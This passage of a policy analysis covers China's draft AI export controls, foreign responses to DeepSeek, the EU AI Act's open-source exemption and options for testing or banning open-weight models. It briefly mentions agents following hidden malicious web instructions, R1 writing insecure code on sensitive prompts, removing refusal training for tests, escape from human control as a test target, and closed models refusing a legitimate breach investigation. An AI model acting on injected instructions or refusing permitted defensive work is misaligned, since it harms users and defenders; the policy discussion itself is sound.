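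Protecting valuable technology explains these details better. A foreign company that buys a private copy or takes over the developer can gain know-how that nobody else has. Publication gives no single competitor that advantage, and it has already brought China foreign users and prestige. Developers can also publish weights while keeping their data and training methods private. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who describe the revision as a way to prevent the loss of core technologies. The solar items also support this explanation, since most have little to do with hacking, although the ministry gave national security reasons for them too.

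The strongest evidence for this explanation is a dispute that did not involve an open-weight release. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 China's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus said it had ended the deal. Rong argues that the case did much to shape the new controls. One of the events that now requires registration is a change of control to a foreign owner, as in the Meta deal.

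The ministry calls the revision routine and denies that the controls target any country. It also says that other major economies control such technologies. The United States had done so in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its strongest models. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia told the Associated Press that the draft could be a response to Western countries' demands for sovereignty over key technologies (*China says it will curb tech exports, including AI*, PBS News, 2026). Rong describes the list as a bargaining position in international negotiations on AI.

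Rivalry with the United States explains why Beijing would want the power to restrict exports better than it explains why Beijing would use that power now. If the ministry had wanted to hurt the United States immediately, it would have restricted API access and published weights, since American companies rely on both. The two governments had also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September.

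Of the three explanations, the wish to protect Chinese technology seems to account for most of the draft, while fear of cyberattacks accounts for some of its prohibitions. Companies probably influenced the exemptions, since the ministry said it had consulted the main ones before publishing the draft, and the limits on foreign downloads that officials discussed in July had become automatic licences by October. K3 may have made officials more aware of what China could lose, or prouder of what it was giving away, but the talks and the Manus case both came before it.

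## What other governments did and which controls still work

Only China can require Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to register or get a licence before they publish a model. After DeepSeek released R1, other governments acted against what they could control, mainly DeepSeek's app and its use on official devices. Most did not restrict the weights.

### Early action against DeepSeek

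On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they kept it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days later the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

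In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads of its app while the privacy regulator investigated. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of prompts, to companies in China and the United States without consent. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Taiwan and Australia restricted only official use, on security grounds.

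| | Start | Legal basis | What it covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | EU data protection law | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data | No end date |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Government rules on products that endanger cybersecurity | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | No end date |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Direction under the government's protective security policy | Federal government systems and devices | No end date |
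| South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | New downloads of the app | Ended 28 April 2025 |

The three measures without an end date are probably still in force. None of the four stopped a private company from downloading R1. Data protection law applied to DeepSeek because its service collected personal data, but someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. Australia's direction covers DeepSeek "products" as well as its apps and websites, so it may cover copies of the weights, but only on government systems. In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products but explicitly excluded open models that people run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

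Running a model locally also doesn't remove the model's own flaws. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. A privacy regulator has no obvious power to deal with this kind of flaw.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

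The EU's AI Act regulates models directly. Since 2 August 2025, developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU have had to prepare technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and, if they are based outside the EU, don't have to appoint a representative there.

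A developer can lose the exemption if its licence is too restrictive. To qualify under the Act, the developer must use a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Under European Commission guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires some companies to get separate permission for commercial use. K3's licence seems to fail this test because, according to Just Security, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

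A developer also loses the exemption if its model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whatever the model's licence.

The earlier approximation for training computation (6 × active weights × training tokens) roughly shows which models this affects. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. K3, with 104 billion active weights, would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and Moonshot probably used more. R1 therefore seems to qualify for the exemption, while K3 probably fails on both grounds.

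The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too short a time to show how strictly it will treat open models.

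The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot could obey by deleting its files from Hugging Face, but it could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. For open-weight models, threatening a fine before release is therefore more useful than ordering a recall afterwards, provided the developer does enough business in Europe for the fine to matter.

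### Open weights and national independence

A government that relies on a closed foreign model can lose access to it overnight, as foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did under US export controls in June 2026. The US Commerce Department soon lifted the controls, but *US export controls on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted* warns that controls could return if companies fail to meet the government's security expectations.

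No foreign government can switch off a model whose weights are already on a country's own servers. Open weights also spare a government the cost of training a large model from scratch. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language models, and the developers of 40 disclose how they are building them. Of these 40, 19 build on an existing open-weight model and another four combine this with training from scratch, so more than half depend at least partly on weights that someone else published.

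This independence has limits. A country still needs chips to run the model, and most advanced AI chips are American designs. K3's licence also gives Moonshot some power over large companies that want to host the model. CFG, a European think tank, argues that if Europe adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it would only swap one dependency for another. In September, Chinmayi Sharma similarly argued in Lawfare that free weights can still tie users to the Chinese technology around them.

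The most important limit on a country's reliance on open models is that someone must keep publishing better ones. CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) that China's draft export controls could mark a shift in its long support for open models. The draft is mild, but foreign governments can no longer assume that the next strong Chinese model will be free to download.

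An old model remains usable but falls behind. K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models by 93 days on 3 December 2026. If nobody published a better open-weight model for a year, that lag would grow to 458 days. A government that had built on K3.1 Pro could switch to a model from Meta, Amazon or the French company Mistral, but it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. A government that wants independence is therefore safer if it can switch between publishers in several countries than if it has a copy of one model.

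### Where a government can still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on these models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. The answer depends on where a government intervenes and whether the weights are already public.

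| Where a government acts | What it can stop before publication | What it can stop after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Delay or weaken the model by limiting chips and distillation | Nothing for this model, but it can delay the next one |
| Decision to publish | The developer's own government can require tests or forbid release | Only later versions |
| Hosting sites | Uploads to sites in its territory | New downloads from those sites |
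| Cloud providers | Access through local clouds, if the developer sells any | Hosting by companies it regulates |
| Procurement | Plans to use the model in public services | Use by government and its contractors |
| Commercial use | Investment in products that would depend on the model | Open sale of products built on it |
| Misuse | Some abuse of the developer's API | Some crimes, through policing and better defences |

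Before a model exists, a foreign government can do little except try to limit its training. Restricting chips doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but it also slows harmless work, and Moonshot built K3 despite the restrictions. In August, Schiffer wrote in Just Security that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. That time could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix software.

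A control on publication can prevent every later problem, but only the developer's own government can reliably impose one. In the United States, it would also raise a First Amendment question. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still consider a restriction on open releases a prior restraint, an order that stops expression before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

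American export rules have largely exempted open weights because nobody can contain their distribution after publication, as Tech Policy Press reported in July. That is a good reason not to require licences for files already online, but a much weaker one for exempting a model that an American company has not yet published, since the company still has the only copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares rules in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model. It proposes several levels of openness, with more access for models that developers have shown to be safer.

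Hosting sites have very little time to remove a model before people copy it. Someone with a one-gigabit connection can download K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights in a little over three hours. If the US government ordered Hugging Face, an American company, to delete K3 a day after release, the order would mostly stop people who had not planned ahead, because many others would already have the weights and Moonshot could offer the files on a Chinese site.

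Once a model has been published, cloud providers are a better target for controls, at least for very large models. Few organisations can run K3 themselves, so a rule for American clouds would affect most American users. Just Security proposes using the Commerce Department's powers over technology supply chains and gives two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian company, because Russian law could force it to help the country's intelligence services. In January 2025 the department restricted a whole category of technology, Chinese and Russian systems for connected cars. Either approach would miss foreign clouds and models small enough to run on a laptop.

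Governments can control their own purchases without deciding what everyone else may use. Just Security describes how a voluntary NIST standard for protecting sensitive information later became a condition of defence contracts. A standard for AI models could spread the same way, first among cautious companies and then through government contracts.

Rules on commercial use reach further, because a company that sells a product openly is easy to find and has something to lose, but they do little about criminals. For misuse, the Atlantic Council recommends that governments "regulate conduct, not code", which in practice means punishing an attack whichever model the attacker used. This leaves honest users alone, but many attackers work from countries that won't arrest them. Better defences help whether or not anyone catches the attacker, and governments can prepare them sooner if they test new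 models regularly. The US telecommunications agency NTIA described continuous government testing as an option in an earlier review of open weights.

### What a ban would have cost Hugging Face

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in, and a ban could prevent this kind of use. Closed models had refused the job because their developers could not tell whether such requests came from a victim or an attacker. In the account Uren quotes, AI agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

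Finishing in hours instead of days mattered because an intruder can keep using a stolen password until someone finds out. Keeping the log in-house also mattered because it contained details of those credentials.

A rule against American companies using Chinese weights at all would have caused this loss. A company that obeyed it would have lost the tool, while an intruder could have kept an illegal copy. A ban on federal purchases, or on cloud companies offering Chinese models to customers, would not have affected Hugging Face.

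The case is better evidence for having some capable open-weight model than for needing a Chinese one. GLM-5.2 was the top-scoring open-weight model at the time, but a weaker American one might have been good enough to read a log, and nobody has published a comparison. Closed developers could also reduce the need for open-weight models by approving defenders for access in advance. According to Uren's newsletter, Anthropic and OpenAI already give leading security firms access to advanced hacking models through special programmes. Advance approval would help a company that had signed up before an attack, but the company would still have to send its logs to someone else.

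### Banning models or testing them

A simple calculation helps to show when a ban is worthwhile. Let B be the yearly value that honest users get from a model, beyond what the best permitted alternative would give them. Let H be the yearly harm the model adds. If a ban stops a share h of the honest value and a share m of the harm, it does more good than harm when

mH > hB.

Suppose a ban would eliminate 90% of a model's value to honest users but only 20% of the harm. The harm would have to be more than 4.5 times the model's total value to them (0.9 ÷ 0.2) to justify the ban. These numbers are invented, but for cyberattacks, a ban would probably eliminate a much smaller share of the harm than of the value to honest users, since criminals are less likely than businesses to obey a rule about downloads.

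The calculation changes if the harm falls on honest users. When a company's agent follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or a model writes insecure code for a hospital, the victims are customers who would have obeyed the ban, so m could be as high as h. Commercial controls are therefore much better suited to reducing harm from unsafe products than harm from criminals.

Both Just Security articles propose using tests to decide which models companies may offer. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing both American and foreign models for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. The article treats alleged copying as a separate matter for the US International Trade Commission, which can already block imports of infringing products.

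*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes starting with published tests and voluntary standards, then using the results to justify limits on hosting. The tests would cover security flaws and a model's "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and the paper estimates that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. The system would therefore have much the same effect as a ban at first, though developers could see which faults to fix. The narrower tests in *Regulate, Don't Ban* are easier to defend as safety rules, because American models could fail them too.

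Either system would have to decide which version of an open-weight model to test. If testers leave the model's refusal training in place, they will learn little about what a criminal could do once that training is removed. If they remove it first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, most of the strongest open-weight models might eventually fail, wherever they came from. A sensible rule could require tests of the complete service that a host sells, including its filters, to protect ordinary customers. Tests of the altered weights would then mainly inform the decision to publish, since failing them after publication would not take the model away from anyone who wanted to misuse it.

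Once a model's weights are public, governments can test it without the foreign developer's cooperation, and the joint British and American test of K3 showed that they can do so quickly. According to a Just Security article, American testers also examined R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months. The article estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

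Conditional access is better than a ban on Chinese models for most commercial uses, because it lets safe models through and catches unsafe American ones. But the tests would have to come before release to stop a dangerous Chinese model from becoming public, and that requires Beijing's agreement. *Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests inviting China to help build an international testing agency, and notes that China already screens models for political content before it lets companies offer them to the public. The automatic licence in China's October draft would give officials another chance to require safety tests, although the draft does not make the licence depend on them.
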